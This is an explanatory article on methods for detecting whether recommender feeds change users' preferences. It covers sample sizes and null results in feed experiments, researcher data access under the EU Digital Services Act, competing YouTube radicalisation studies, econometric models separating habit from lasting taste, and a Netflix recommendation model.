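The number of users needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose each group has n users and the outcome has an SD of 1. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of √(2/n). An estimate counts as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates also vary around the true effect, so to have an 80% chance of a significant result the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 plus another 0.84). Setting the effect d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

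n ≈ 15.7 / d².

A baseline survey reduces the number of people a study needs. Someone who felt cold towards the other party in March will probably still feel cold in May, so a researcher who knows the March answers can remove the variation in the May answers that they predict. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, the first explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in the second, and the study needs only 36% as many people.

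| True effect | Users per group | Users per group with a baseline survey (correlation 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 390 | 140 |
| 0.12 SD | 1,100 | 390 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 2,300 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 6,300 |

The saving depends on using the baseline in a regression. Subtracting each person's first answer from the second requires a slightly larger sample (about 7,000 per group in the last row), and if the correlation is below 0.5, subtracting is worse than ignoring the baseline.

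Measuring each person's preferences more precisely can help as much as adding more people. In the earlier example, a recommender raises sport from 27% to 31% of picks. If people's true sport shares have an SD of 15 percentage points and each person makes 10 picks, chance adds noise to the observed shares, so the 4-point effect is about 0.20 SD and the study needs around 400 users per group. With 40 picks each, the effect is 0.24 SD and 270 users per group are enough.

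Changes in slow-moving attitudes are much harder to detect. If a new feed stopped the rise in American polarization for eight weeks, the thermometer gap would change by about 0.09 points, or 0.003 SD. Detecting that would require over two million users per group, or about 800,000 with a good baseline survey.

The formula gives the number of people who must receive the full treatment and answer the final survey. If a browser extension changes only half of what each person sees, because the rest is on a phone, an effect of 0.06 SD may shrink to 0.03, and the study needs four times as many users. Of the participants Stray and colleagues analysed, 53% answered a follow-up survey. At that rate, a study needs nearly 12,000 people per group at the start to end with 6,300. Their recruiters screened over 250,000 people to find 9,386 who kept the extension for a week, at a cost of more than $400,000.

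### What a null result rules out

If an experiment with 1,100 users per group and no baseline survey finds an effect of 0.01 SD on the thermometer gap, the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.09 SD. This is good evidence against an effect of 0.2 SD, but it can't rule out 0.09 SD, which with an SD of 35 is about three points, or five years of the national trend. A study this size would nearly always fail to detect a true effect of 0.03 SD.

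A results table should therefore let readers work out the interval for every outcome. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being or news knowledge. The well-being estimate was −0.003 SD, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.03, so any effect was very small. The interval for news knowledge ran from −0.11 to 0.07, so a loss several times larger than the polarization effect they detected remains possible.

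To claim that a feed has no effect that matters, researchers should name the smallest effect that would matter before they see the data, then check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. Even then, they have ruled out an effect of that size only for the outcome they measured.

### How problems show in a published table

Preregistration means publicly filing the planned outcomes and analysis before the results are in. Readers can then compare the filed list with the results table. Researchers may have dropped a listed outcome because its result was awkward, or added a new one because its result was good. Studies also deviate from their plans for legitimate reasons. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* stopped at about 1,700 pairs of timelines instead of 2,000 because the money ran out. Stopping early does no harm as long as the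 decision didn't depend on the results so far.

Stray and colleagues report several deviations from their preregistration. They merged two planned outcomes into one and, because of a software fault, replaced the planned engagement rate with a raw count. The preregistration also didn't specify precisely how to compute the polarization index, which is a larger concern because their main finding depends on it.

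An index combines several questions into one score, so that the noise in individual answers partly cancels out. If two questions have a correlation of 0.5 and the treatment moves both equally, averaging them cuts the required sample by a quarter. However, the average can hide which question moved. The polarization index in Stray and colleagues' study fell by 0.027 SD (p < 0.05), but no single component passed the 5% threshold. The thermometer gap fell by 1.5 points, with an interval from −3.0 to just above zero, and its star in the table means p < 0.1. By the point estimates, about half of that fall came from people rating their own party less warmly, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

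When a study measures many outcomes, some will look significant by luck. If 20 independent tests all have true effects of zero, the chance that at least one passes the 5% threshold is 64%. Stray and colleagues report eight survey outcomes for each of five algorithms, which makes forty estimates. Five of these pass the threshold, while chance alone would produce about two. This suggests that some of the effects are real but doesn't show which.

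Their pooled estimate for all five algorithms, with a p-value of about 0.02, is better evidence because they planned the pooling in advance. The strictest common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes. With eight outcomes the threshold becomes 0.006, and the polarization result would not pass. But this correction is severe when outcomes are related, and the estimates for all five algorithms pointed the same way. The Twitter study, with 26 outcomes, controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. All its significant results remained significant at a false discovery rate of 1%.

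Drop-out can make a treatment seem to change people's feelings when it doesn't. Suppose two groups of 100 people each have 50 warm members, who rate the other party at 60, and 50 cold members, who rate it at 20, and the treatment changes nobody's feelings. In the treatment group, 20 cold members quit because the new feed irritates them. In the control group, 20 warm members quit because they are bored. The remaining members average 45 in the treatment group and 35 in the control group, a gap of 10 points, even though both groups lost a fifth of their members.

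Equal drop-out rates are therefore reassuring but don't rule out bias. Stray and colleagues found that treatment changed the completion rate by only 0.3 percentage points. They also checked whether characteristics predicted completion differently in the treatment group and found no sign that they did, but this check covers only the characteristics they recorded. Their rule that participants had to keep the extension for a week was safer, because everyone saw the normal feed for at least the first 14 days, so the treatment couldn't yet have driven anyone away. In the Twitter study each user rated both timelines, so drop-out could make the sample less typical but couldn't leave different people rating each timeline.

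The N in a table can mislead for the same reason. The polarization estimate has an N of 12,730, more than the 9,386 participants, because it counts completed surveys. The study can measure change only in the people who answered at least one follow-up survey, about 5,000 of them.

Blinding keeps participants from knowing which group they are in. Guessing a study's aim distorts the comparison only if one group guesses it more often, or acts on the guess more, than the other. Differences in loading time can easily reveal the group, so Stray and colleagues sent the control group's posts through the same server and delayed every response by the same half second. Piccardi and colleagues also recommend this. In their experiment on X, the feed took about three seconds longer to load, and only 24 of 1,256 participants mentioned it afterwards.

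Researchers can't hide the recommended content from users, so a user who suddenly sees news from outlets she never followed may well realise that she is in the treatment group. Few published tables include a measure of this, but researchers can add one by asking participants at the end which group they think they were in. If both groups guess "treatment" equally often, knowing about the treatment is unlikely to explain the difference in their survey answers.

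## Read long records of what users watched

Experiments of that size are slow and expensive, but records of what people watched already exist, and some cover hundreds of thousands of people over several years. An observational panel is a group whose behaviour researchers record over time without trying to change it. Panels can capture changes too slow for an eight-week experiment to detect, but most don't include the videos that the recommender offered and the user didn't watch.

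| Record | What it covers | Videos shown but not chosen | Other gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing panel | Web addresses a person visits, on any site | Missing, unless the software saves whole pages | Often phones and apps |
| Platform's own logs | What users saw and did on one platform | Included | Other platforms; outsiders rarely get them |
| Donated viewing history | Videos a user watched on one platform | Missing on YouTube, partly included on TikTok | People who won't donate |
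| Public comments | Who commented, where and when | Missing | Everyone who watches silently |

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used a browsing panel from the market-research company Nielsen, with 309,813 Americans who visited YouTube on a desktop computer. The panel records which videos people watched and which page they came from, but not the other videos on offer. It also leaves out phones, although about 40% of mobile users visited YouTube in a given month, compared with 20% of desktop users.

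Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, also recorded the other videos users were offered. Their browser extension saved each YouTube page with its list of about 18 recommendations. But they had only 1,181 participants, and the extension didn't work on phones either.

Outsiders without a panel often use public counts. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) measures a video's reach as its plays divided by the creator's follower count, and acknowledges that this mixes TikTok's ranking decisions with the audience's behaviour. Separating the two would require the platform's logs.

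Users can also donate their own records, because European data protection law entitles them to a copy. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) found that YouTube supplied a user's entire watch history, TikTok about six months and Instagram at most two weeks. TikTok plays one video at a time, so its history should include many videos the user swiped past, which makes it closer to a record of what the user was shown. But according to *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), the file lists only each video's address and start time, so researchers have to infer how long someone watched from when the next video began. Few people in that study donated. It invited 1,590 survey participants, 430 signed up, and 203 of those never came back.

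### What access researchers have in 2026

The main legal route to platforms' records is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), whose strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that Article 40 treats public and non-public data separately. Since 2023, researchers have been able to ask a platform directly for data already visible on its pages. For non-public data, they must apply through a national regulator, under rules that came fully into effect in October 2025. Either way, researchers can be based anywhere, but they must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content.

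Access to public data has improved, mostly through enforcement. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the Commission found X had accepted only 4.7% of data requests. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one research organisation access, treating access as a right that researchers can enforce in court. In July the Commission accepted X's promise to provide free access through its API (an interface for downloading data by program) and to stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect public data automatically. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) cautions that it isn't yet clear how X will vet applicants.

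Progress on non-public data has been slower. The European Commission (2026) counted 49 applications by 19 May 2026. The next day, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quoted an EU official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access. One team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened and learned almost four months later that its application had failed five of seven criteria (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don’t succeed*, 2026).

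*The Great Data Standoff* (2025) lists what TikTok's research API returns, and the list doesn't include the most important data for measuring preference change, the history of what a user saw in the For You feed. Non-public impression logs would fill that gap but, as in Omar's case, they still couldn't distinguish a changed taste from better matching.

### Two studies of YouTube

In the late 2010s, journalists and some researchers argued that YouTube's recommender gradually led ordinary viewers towards extreme politics. Two large studies tested this with different records and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

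For *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues collected 72 million public comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels and sorted the channels into four types. "Alt-right" channels promoted fringe ideas such as a white ethnostate. "Alt-lite" creators denied being white supremacist but often flirted with such ideas. The "Intellectual Dark Web" was a loose set of academics and podcast hosts who discussed controversial subjects such as race and IQ. Popular media channels served as a comparison.

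The researchers checked whether people who at first commented only on Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web channels later commented on Alt-right channels. Of those who started in 2017 and could still be tracked in 2018, about 12% did. That is more than 60,000 people, but only about 5% of the 1.25 million who started, because most of the group could no longer be tracked. People who had commented only on media channels moved much less often, at around 5%. Roughly 40% of those commenting on Alt-right channels in 2018 had earlier commented only on channels in the two milder communities.

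The study also collected over 2 million recommendations in 2019 and simulated a user who followed them at random for five steps. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the simulated user came across an Alt-right channel in about one in 25 attempts when following recommended channels, and about one in 2,000 when following recommended videos. The researchers collected the recommendations without logging in, so they were not personalised.

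Horta Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that there was strong evidence of radicalisation on YouTube, but they didn't claim to have shown that the recommender caused it. They wrote that their work gives "little insight on why" radicalisation happens.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues used Nielsen panel data from January 2016 to December 2019, covering over 21 million video views. They labelled 974 political channels from far left to far right, with a separate "anti-woke" category for channels defined by their opposition to progressive social movements. Each month they grouped viewers of political videos by the category they watched most. The far-right group made up about 0.05% of users and shrank slightly after late 2016. Its members were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites.

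Hosseinmardi and colleagues reasoned that if the recommender pushed people to the far right, far-right videos should appear more often late in a viewing session and in longer sessions. They found neither pattern. Of the far-right videos people watched, 36% came directly after another YouTube video, 41% after a page outside YouTube, and most of the rest after the YouTube homepage, a search or a channel page. They concluded that people mostly watched what they already preferred, but acknowledged that their evidence couldn't rule out the recommender as a cause.

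### Does movement towards extreme channels show influence?

Comment records can show movement even in people whose viewing never changes. Suppose a woman watches both milder and Alt-right channels throughout, and each of her comments has a one in ten chance of being on an Alt-right video. If she makes five comments in her first year, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five are on milder channels, and the study would count her as a milder-only commenter. If she makes five more the next year, there is a 41% chance that at least one is on an Alt-right video, which would make her a migrant. The comparison with media channels doesn't remove this problem, because people who comment on mainstream news probably include fewer viewers like her.

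The supply of Alt-right videos also grew. By 2016 the Alt-right channels had published a little over 20% of the videos that the researchers collected from them, compared with almost 40% for the media and Alt-lite channels. Someone who would have enjoyed Alt-right videos in 2012 had few to comment on, so they may have started commenting later because more videos were available.

Even if people did start watching more extreme videos, this could be preference revelation, which would produce the same pattern of comments. The study also did not observe what YouTube recommended to any of the commenters. They may have followed a link from another site or seen a favourite podcaster interview an Alt-right guest.

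The study measured movement in only one direction. Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured it both ways and found that in an average month 2% of the anti-woke group moved to the far-right group, while 6% of the far-right group moved to the anti-woke group. They take this as evidence against anti-woke channels being a gateway to the far right. But these are percentages of groups that differ in size. About 764,000 Americans a month watched some anti-woke content and 335,000 watched some far-right content. If the groups were these sizes, about 15,000 people would move towards the far right each month and 20,000 away from it, so movement towards the far right would be common even though the net flow ran the other way.

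### Does a flat average show no influence?

The far-right audience didn't grow, but it watched more. Far-right videos rose from 0.17% of all YouTube watch time in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, and anti-woke videos rose from 0.31% to 1.02%. More viewing without a larger audience is what one would expect if the recommender strengthened existing viewers' tastes, but it would also happen if the videos got better or casual viewers left.

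An audience can also stay the same size while many of its members change. In this panel, a group of 0.05% is at most about 155 people. If YouTube interested ten new people in far-right videos every month while ten others lost interest, the total would stay the same. The recommender could also push some users towards extreme content and others away from it. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), a paper on alternative ranking methods, describes the evidence on YouTube's modern recommender as mixed and says that several studies found a moderating effect. When a few people do most of the extreme viewing, we can learn little about them from a population average.

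The session test is good evidence against a rapid pull within one sitting. It is much weaker evidence against slow influence, because 80% of sessions contained a single video. A recommender could influence users over months by changing what appears on their homepages, without far-right videos clustering at the end of long sessions.

The figures on how people reached far-right videos probably understate the recommender's role. YouTube's homepage also shows personalised recommendations, so adding its 8% to the 36% gives 44%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also note that someone with several browser tabs open may appear to have come from an outside site when YouTube suggested the video. Counting views can also miss a recommendation's later effects. If one recommended video in 2016 led someone to visit a channel directly 200 times, 200 of those 201 views would count as her own choice.

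### Does taste outside YouTube show that it came first?

The threefold figure doesn't depend on whether people started with far-right websites or far-right videos. The overlap between the two audiences fits the idea that viewers brought their taste to YouTube, but someone could also discover a commentator on YouTube and then start reading his website. Even a person who read such sites before watching any political videos may have found them through another platform's recommender. In that case YouTube would not be responsible for the taste, but a recommender still might be.

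Chen and colleagues could better tell whether attitudes or viewing came first, because they used survey answers from 2018 to predict viewing between July and December 2020. People who had scored high on hostile sexism in 2018 spent much more time on "alternative" channels, a category that overlaps with the Alt-lite and the Intellectual Dark Web. People who subscribed to at least one of these channels accounted for 93% of their views.

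The researchers also counted a visit as a "rabbit hole" if a user followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel of a more extreme type than the video she was watching, and she did not subscribe to that channel or any other of its type. This happened in 0.01% of video visits, among 3% of participants.

This is the strongest of these studies on how people reached extreme videos, because it recorded the recommendations. It covers YouTube after 2019, when the company said it had reduced recommendations of borderline content. The researchers concede that YouTube may have contributed to participants' resentment before the 2018 survey. Participants may also have found the channels they subscribed to through earlier recommendations. Excluding subscribers therefore removes both people who already had a taste for extreme videos and people who had acquired it from YouTube.

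Repeated surveys help less than one might expect. In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later about their willingness to support illegal or violent action for their causes. They also collected the participants' YouTube histories in between. They compared 52 people who became more extreme with 286 whose views stayed about the same. Over the year, the videos watched by those who became more extreme contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more grievance language.

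But the timing doesn't fit a simple story of influence. The angry language in the first group's videos fell by more than a quarter over the year, while in the other group's it rose by 11%. The first group may have liked angry videos before the study began, or earlier videos may have affected them later.

Each person answered questions on two issues, and the researchers chose the 52 using whichever score had risen more. The larger of two noisy changes is positive on average even when nobody's views have changed, so noise alone could account for much, perhaps all, of the average shift of 0.47 points. Some of the 52 may simply have answered erratically.

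Chandio and Nithyanand also used a Granger causality test to check whether the language in newly published videos helped predict the language in what people watched a few days later. For the group that became more extreme, anger in published videos predicted anger in watched videos, and vice versa. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish causation. The invasion of Ukraine, for example, could have increased anger in both, with viewers and channels reacting at different speeds.

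### A checklist for viewing records

Hosseinmardi and colleagues list some patterns that would be evidence for or against the recommender's influence. The table adds others and gives an alternative explanation for each.

| Pattern in the records | Counts | Other ways it could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Users with no earlier sign of interest reach the content through recommendations | For induced change | The recommender found a latent taste |
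| Users mostly arrive through links, searches or subscriptions | Against | Earlier recommendations led to the subscriptions and searches |
| Users read similar material elsewhere before they first watch it on the platform | Against | Another feed created the taste, or the platform did before the records begin |
| The content becomes more common as sessions go on | For | The recommender learns the user's mood during the session |
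| Users shown the same amount of the content choose it more often than before | For | The recommender picks better examples, or the user has formed a habit |
| Interest continues on other sites after the recommender stops showing the content | For | A revealed taste lasts as well as a new one |
| Average viewing stays flat | Against a large effect in one direction | Effects cancel out, or affect very few people |

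Several of these patterns together are better evidence than any one. The strongest case for induced change would be a user whose records, covering years on and off the platform, show no sign of interest in a type of content before the platform repeatedly recommends it. The user would then begin to choose it more often at the same level of exposure, and later seek it out elsewhere. Almost no dataset open to outside researchers contains all of this. Chen and colleagues had the recommendations but at most about five months of browsing per person, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues had up to four years of browsing but no recommendations.

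Even that case would not be conclusive, because a user with a latent preference and a user without one may have identical records up to the first recommended video. Researchers can try to tell them apart with a statistical model of habit and lasting taste, which requires assumptions about how people choose. Another approach is to find or create differences in exposure that don't depend on what the users already liked.

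## Separate habit from lasting taste with a statistical model

People who watched a political video yesterday are more likely than other people to watch one today. Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981), which studies married women's employment, gives two explanations for this kind of pattern. The first, true state dependence, is that an experience changes a person's preferences, prices or constraints, so that an otherwise identical person without the experience would behave differently afterwards. The second, spurious state dependence, is that people differ in lasting ways that the data don't record (unobserved heterogeneity), and past behaviour predicts later behaviour only because it reflects those differences.

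Lasting differences in taste can look like a large habit effect. Suppose half of an app's users watch politics each day with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, regardless of what they watched before. Among people who watched yesterday, 80% belong to the first group, so the share watching today is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Among those who didn't, 80% belong to the second group, so the share is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A researcher who pooled all the users could easily mistake this 36-percentage-point gap for habit.

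Heckman pictured each person drawing a ball from an urn every day and acting only if the ball is red. In the example above, the urns hold different mixtures that never change. Under true state dependence, drawing a red ball adds more red balls to the urn. He also described urns whose contents drift at random, regardless of what is drawn. His data on women's work partly fit this last case, because the unmeasured differences between women faded as the time between choices grew. After he allowed for these differences, having worked before still raised the chance of working now for women past their childbearing years. Methods that handled the differences badly greatly overstated this effect.

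### Compare orderings with the same total

Several days of data per person make it possible to remove the effect of lasting taste. In each person's record, 1 marks a day with political viewing and 0 a day without. If a user watches with probability p every day, regardless of earlier viewing, then the records 110, 101 and 011 all have probability p²(1 − p). The three are equally likely for any p, so they are also equally common in a population that mixes keen and indifferent users. In the example, each makes up 8% of three-day records. If watching one day raises the chance of watching the next, 110 becomes more common than 101.

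The size of the effect can also be estimated from four days of data. Suppose a day of watching triples everyone's odds of watching the next day. One user's odds are 1 to 4 after a day off, so they are 3 to 4 after a day of watching. A keener user's odds go from 4 to 1 up to 12 to 1. The records 1100 and 1010 have the same total, first day and last day. Given that the first user watched on day one, the rest of the record has probability 3/7 × 4/7 × 4/5 for 1100 and 4/7 × 1/5 × 4/7 for 1010, a ratio of exactly 3. The ratio is also 3 for the keener user, so it measures state dependence however tastes are spread across users.

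Only users who watch on some days and not others contribute to the estimate. It also assumes that each user's taste stays constant over the four days. Suppose instead that users move between keen spells, when their chance of watching is 0.8, and indifferent spells, when it is 0.2. Each day they have a 10% chance of switching, for reasons unrelated to what they watch. Then 110 and 011 each appear in 9.6% of records and 101 in only 8.2%, even though watching has no effect on later watching. An election campaign could produce such spells in many users at once.

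### The recommender makes runs too

Heckman's problem became a standard one in research on shopping. Unlike a supermarket shelf, a feed rearranges itself for each user after each choice.

Suppose Ines has a 10% chance of watching any political video she is shown. If she watched none yesterday, the app shows her 5 today, and the chance that she watches at least one is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If she watched at least one yesterday, the app shows her 15, and the chance is 79%. Her interest in any given political video never changes. Yet if we record 1 for each day she watches a political video and 0 for each day she doesn't, 110 is nearly twice as common in her record as 101, and 1100 is 5.6 times as common as 1010.

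The comparison of orderings correctly detects state dependence here, because Heckman's definition covers changed constraints and yesterday's viewing changed what was on offer today. But Ines's preferences stayed the same, so this isn't an induced preference change. On a feed, a test designed to detect habit detects both habit and the recommender's reaction, so researchers need a model that separates them.

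### Taste, habit and exposure in one equation

A simple version makes the log odds that user i watches politics on day t equal to

αᵢ + γ·yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β·xᵢₜ

where αᵢ is the user's lasting taste, yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is 1 if she watched politics the day before and 0 otherwise, and xᵢₜ is the number of political videos the app shows her that day. The coefficient γ measures the effect of yesterday's viewing at a given level of exposure, and β measures the effect of exposure.

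For Ines, γ is zero. Ten extra videos raise her log odds by 1.72, so β is about 0.17 per video. This can't be learned from her data, because the app always shows her 15 videos after a day of watching and 5 after a day off. An equation with γ = 1.72 and β = 0 fits equally well, as does any pair with γ + 10β = 1.72. Estimating γ and β separately requires days when the number of videos shown differs from what yesterday's viewing would predict, for reasons unrelated to her mood. Adding more users doesn't help if the app treats them all this way.

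The lasting taste αᵢ is harder because nobody observes it and a typical record is too short to estimate it well for each person. Economists deal with it in two main ways.

The random-effects approach assumes a shape for the distribution of tastes across people and estimates that distribution along with γ and β. If the assumed shape is too rigid, the estimate of γ includes some of the lasting differences in taste. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi therefore used a very flexible distribution in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, which studies why shoppers keep buying the same brands. They also tested whether shoppers repeated purchases because they didn't bother to search, were learning about quality, or were under temporary influences that lasted several shopping trips, and concluded that none of these explained the repetition. The study makes a stronger case for true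 state dependence than most, but it covers packaged groceries, in a setting where no recommender was changing the order in which shoppers saw products.

The fixed-effects approach extends the comparison of orderings and assumes nothing about how tastes are distributed. At first, economists could make that comparison only when no other variable, such as price or exposure, affected the choice. *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models with Lagged Dependent Variables* (Honoré and Kyriazidou, 2000) showed how to include such variables. The method takes people observed four times who made the choice on exactly one of the two middle occasions, and compares the two possible orders. It uses only people whose other variables are the same, or nearly the same, on the third and fourth occasions, so that αᵢ cancels.

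Honoré and Kyriazidou also require these variables to be strictly exogenous, which means that a person's choice today can't affect the variables' values tomorrow. A recommender violates this by design. If Ines watched on only one of the two middle days, the app shows her 15 videos after that day and 5 after the other. Her exposure on days three and four is then never equal, so the method discards every record that could have been informative. With a less mechanical recommender, some records would remain, but they would be an unusual selection.

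The matching condition also rules out terms for particular dates, such as one for an election week that raises everyone's interest. Dobronyi, Ouyang and Yang (2023), in *Revisiting Panel Data Discrete Choice Models with Lagged Dependent Variables*, identify the model in another way that allows time trends of any form, but they still assume that the other variables are exogenous.

### Records that begin in the middle

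Both approaches have trouble with the first day of a record. The equation uses what the user watched the day before, but a browsing panel usually starts long after the user began watching, so that information is missing. The missing viewing also depends on the user's lasting taste, since someone who loves politics probably watched some political content that day. Economists call this the initial-conditions problem.

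Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) measured how much this problem biases estimates of brand loyalty in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*. Their model describes households choosing between four brands of margarine. A household is "loyal" to the brand it last bought, and loyalty adds an amount γ to that brand's appeal. Researchers had commonly used one of two shortcuts. Some assumed that households had no loyalty when the record began, which attributes the first purchase entirely to taste and makes γ too small. Others used the first purchase to set the household's loyalty and then treated that loyalty as if it had come about by chance. This makes γ too large, because it attributes later purchases of the same brand to loyalty when many of them reflect taste.

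For each possible set of tastes, the correction calculates how likely the household would be to start out loyal to each brand if it had already been shopping for a long time. The estimates of average γ were as follows.

| Data | No loyalty at the start | First loyalty treated as chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 simulated households, true value 1.0 | 0.76 | 3.04 | 1.07 |
| 429 Denver households, 1993–95 | 0.67 | 3.10 | 1.14 |
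| 1,829 American households, 2006–11 | 0.65 | 2.64 | 1.03 |

Simonov and colleagues describe the bias as up to a factor of 2 to 2.5. In the two real datasets, the low estimates are too small by a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7, and the high ones are too large by a factor of about 2.6 or 2.7. The practical difference is bigger than those ratios suggest, because γ works on log odds. For a Denver household with the average γ, loyalty multiplies the odds of buying a brand, rather than nothing, by about 3 under the corrected estimate, and by about 2 and about 22 under the two shortcuts. Simonov's co-authors Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi used the Denver data in an earlier study, which the team now concludes underestimated loyalty.

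The simulated households made 30 shopping trips each, a long record by the standards of this research. But 45% of them never changed their loyalty in that time, and when a household always buys the same brand, its purchases can't show whether it has a strong taste or a strong habit. With 100 purchases per household, equivalent to more than a decade of shopping, the two shortcuts gave estimates of 0.96 and 1.06, close to the true value.

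Simonov and colleagues suggest running both shortcuts and comparing the estimates as a quick check. When the simulated households had no state dependence, both estimates were close to zero. When the effect was moderately positive, the estimates fell on either side of the true value. The check failed when past purchases made a household less likely to buy the same brand again. That is a serious weakness for studying feeds, because people get tired of a subject.

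The correction also assumes that choices had settled into a long-run pattern before the record began. This is reasonable for margarine but much less so for a video app, where the catalogue and the recommender keep changing. A platform can avoid some of the problem by starting each user's record on the day she signed up, before the app had shown her anything, though she may already have been watching politics elsewhere.

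### Ranges that need weaker assumptions

All these models assume a particular formula for choice. *Nonparametric Inference on State Dependence in Unemployment* (Torgovitsky, 2019) avoids this by reporting the full range of sizes of state dependence that are consistent with the data under whatever assumptions a researcher is willing to make. The reason, according to the abstract of a grant for this line of work published by Grantome, is that the usual models rest on arbitrary restrictions and are probably badly wrong in many applications.

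The viewing example shows the reasoning in simplified form. Half of the users watched yesterday, and 68% of them watched today. If that half had skipped yesterday, anywhere from 0 to 100% of them might have watched today. The same range applies to the other half if they had watched yesterday. Without further assumptions, the average effect of watching yesterday could be anywhere from −32 to +68 percentage points.

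Two mild assumptions narrow the possible effect to between 0 and 36 points. If watching politics never makes anyone less likely to watch it the next day, the effect can't be negative. If the people who watched yesterday are on average at least as keen on politics as those who didn't, the effect can't exceed the raw gap of 36 points. The true effect in the example is zero, which is within this range, but two days of data can't distinguish it from the other values.

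Longer records and further assumptions can sometimes rule out zero state dependence. Torgovitsky studied why men with a high school education who are out of work are often still out of work four months later. Using American survey data that began in 2008, he estimated that state dependence accounts for at least 30–40% of this persistence. A similar lower bound for political viewing would be more convincing than a precise estimate from a model with the wrong formula. The bound would still combine the effect of viewing on the user with its effect on the recommender, unless the researcher held exposure fixed.

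### Two million Netflix users

The largest published attempt to model taste, past viewing and recommendations together comes from Netflix. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) uses data on what about 2 million American users watched, from about 7,000 available titles, over 35 days in February and March 2025. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

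In the model, each user chooses one title or nothing each day. The appeal of title j to user i on day t is

Aᵢₜ·Bⱼ + recommendation bonuses + random error.

Bⱼ is a list of numbers that describes the title, and the model learns it from viewing patterns. Aᵢₜ describes the user's tastes on that day. Estimating a separate set of permanent tastes for each of two million people would take too much computing, so the model calculates Aᵢₜ from the sequence of titles the user has watched, weighting some more heavily than others. A title gets a bonus for appearing in the large banner at the top of the homepage, among the 25 recommendations nearest the top left, or among the nearest 100. The bonus can differ between titles but is the same for every user.

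Netflix mostly recommends titles that its system predicts the user will like, so simply comparing recommended and unrecommended titles would exaggerate the bonus. The researchers accounted for the information about users and titles that the recommender had, and treated the remaining variation in recommendations as random. They attribute this variation to exploration, in which the recommender deliberately varies some of what it shows in order to learn. Ines's data lacked days with this kind of variation.

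The assumption could fail if the recommender had information that the researchers left out, so they checked the model against an experiment. For five weeks, each of eight groups of about 1 million users saw more recommendations from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of some others. The titles that were recommended less lost viewing, and the researchers calculated how much of that viewing moved to each other title and how much Netflix lost altogether. They then estimated the model on only the control group and used it to predict these shifts. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results and explained 73% of the variation. Estimating the model on data from the randomised groups gave similar bonuses.

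This is good evidence that the model can predict what people will watch when Netflix changes its recommendations. The researchers used the model to estimate that engagement (the chance that a user watches anything on a given day) would fall by 16% if recommendations were random, by 12% if everyone were recommended the most popular titles, and by 4% under an older personalised method like the one Netflix described in 2015. They think these may be underestimates, because the bonuses reflect users' trust in the current recommender and a worse one might lose that trust.

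They also break down why people watch what Netflix recommends. A user is more likely to watch a title Netflix recommends to them than an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. On average across recommended titles, 51.3% of this gap in probability was selection, meaning that Netflix picks users who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 6.8% was what they call exposure, the extra viewing a recommendation would produce in an average user. The remaining 41.9% was targeting, which is how much more the users Netflix chose responded to the recommendation than an average user would.

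A recommendation roughly tripled an average user's chance of watching. If that chance rose from 1 to 3 in 1,000, the published shares would imply that about 16 in 1,000 targeted users would have watched without a recommendation, and about 30 in 1,000 watched with one. Recommendations can therefore have a large effect on viewing even when the exposure share is small.

In this model, the bonus for a title is the same for everyone, so users respond differently only because their tastes and the alternatives on their screens differ. The same bonus changes the choices of more people among those who were already close to choosing the title. The targeting share therefore doesn't show that the chosen users are more persuadable by temperament.

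None of the three shares estimates induced preference change. Suppose that in January Netflix recommends a Korean drama to a user who has never seen one. She watches it, comes to love the genre, and is much more likely to watch another in February. The model uses her history, so by February it treats Korean drama as one of her tastes. Her February viewing then counts largely as selection, although the taste came from a recommendation. A user who had always liked Korean drama, and whose January viewing only revealed this, could have the same history and get the same Aᵢₜ.

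As with Heckman's urn, her history may reflect tastes she had all along, or watching may have changed them. Zielnicki and colleagues say they wanted to model how preferences evolve more than to separate these two possibilities. The experiment doesn't separate them either, because it measures people's reactions only while their recommendations differ.

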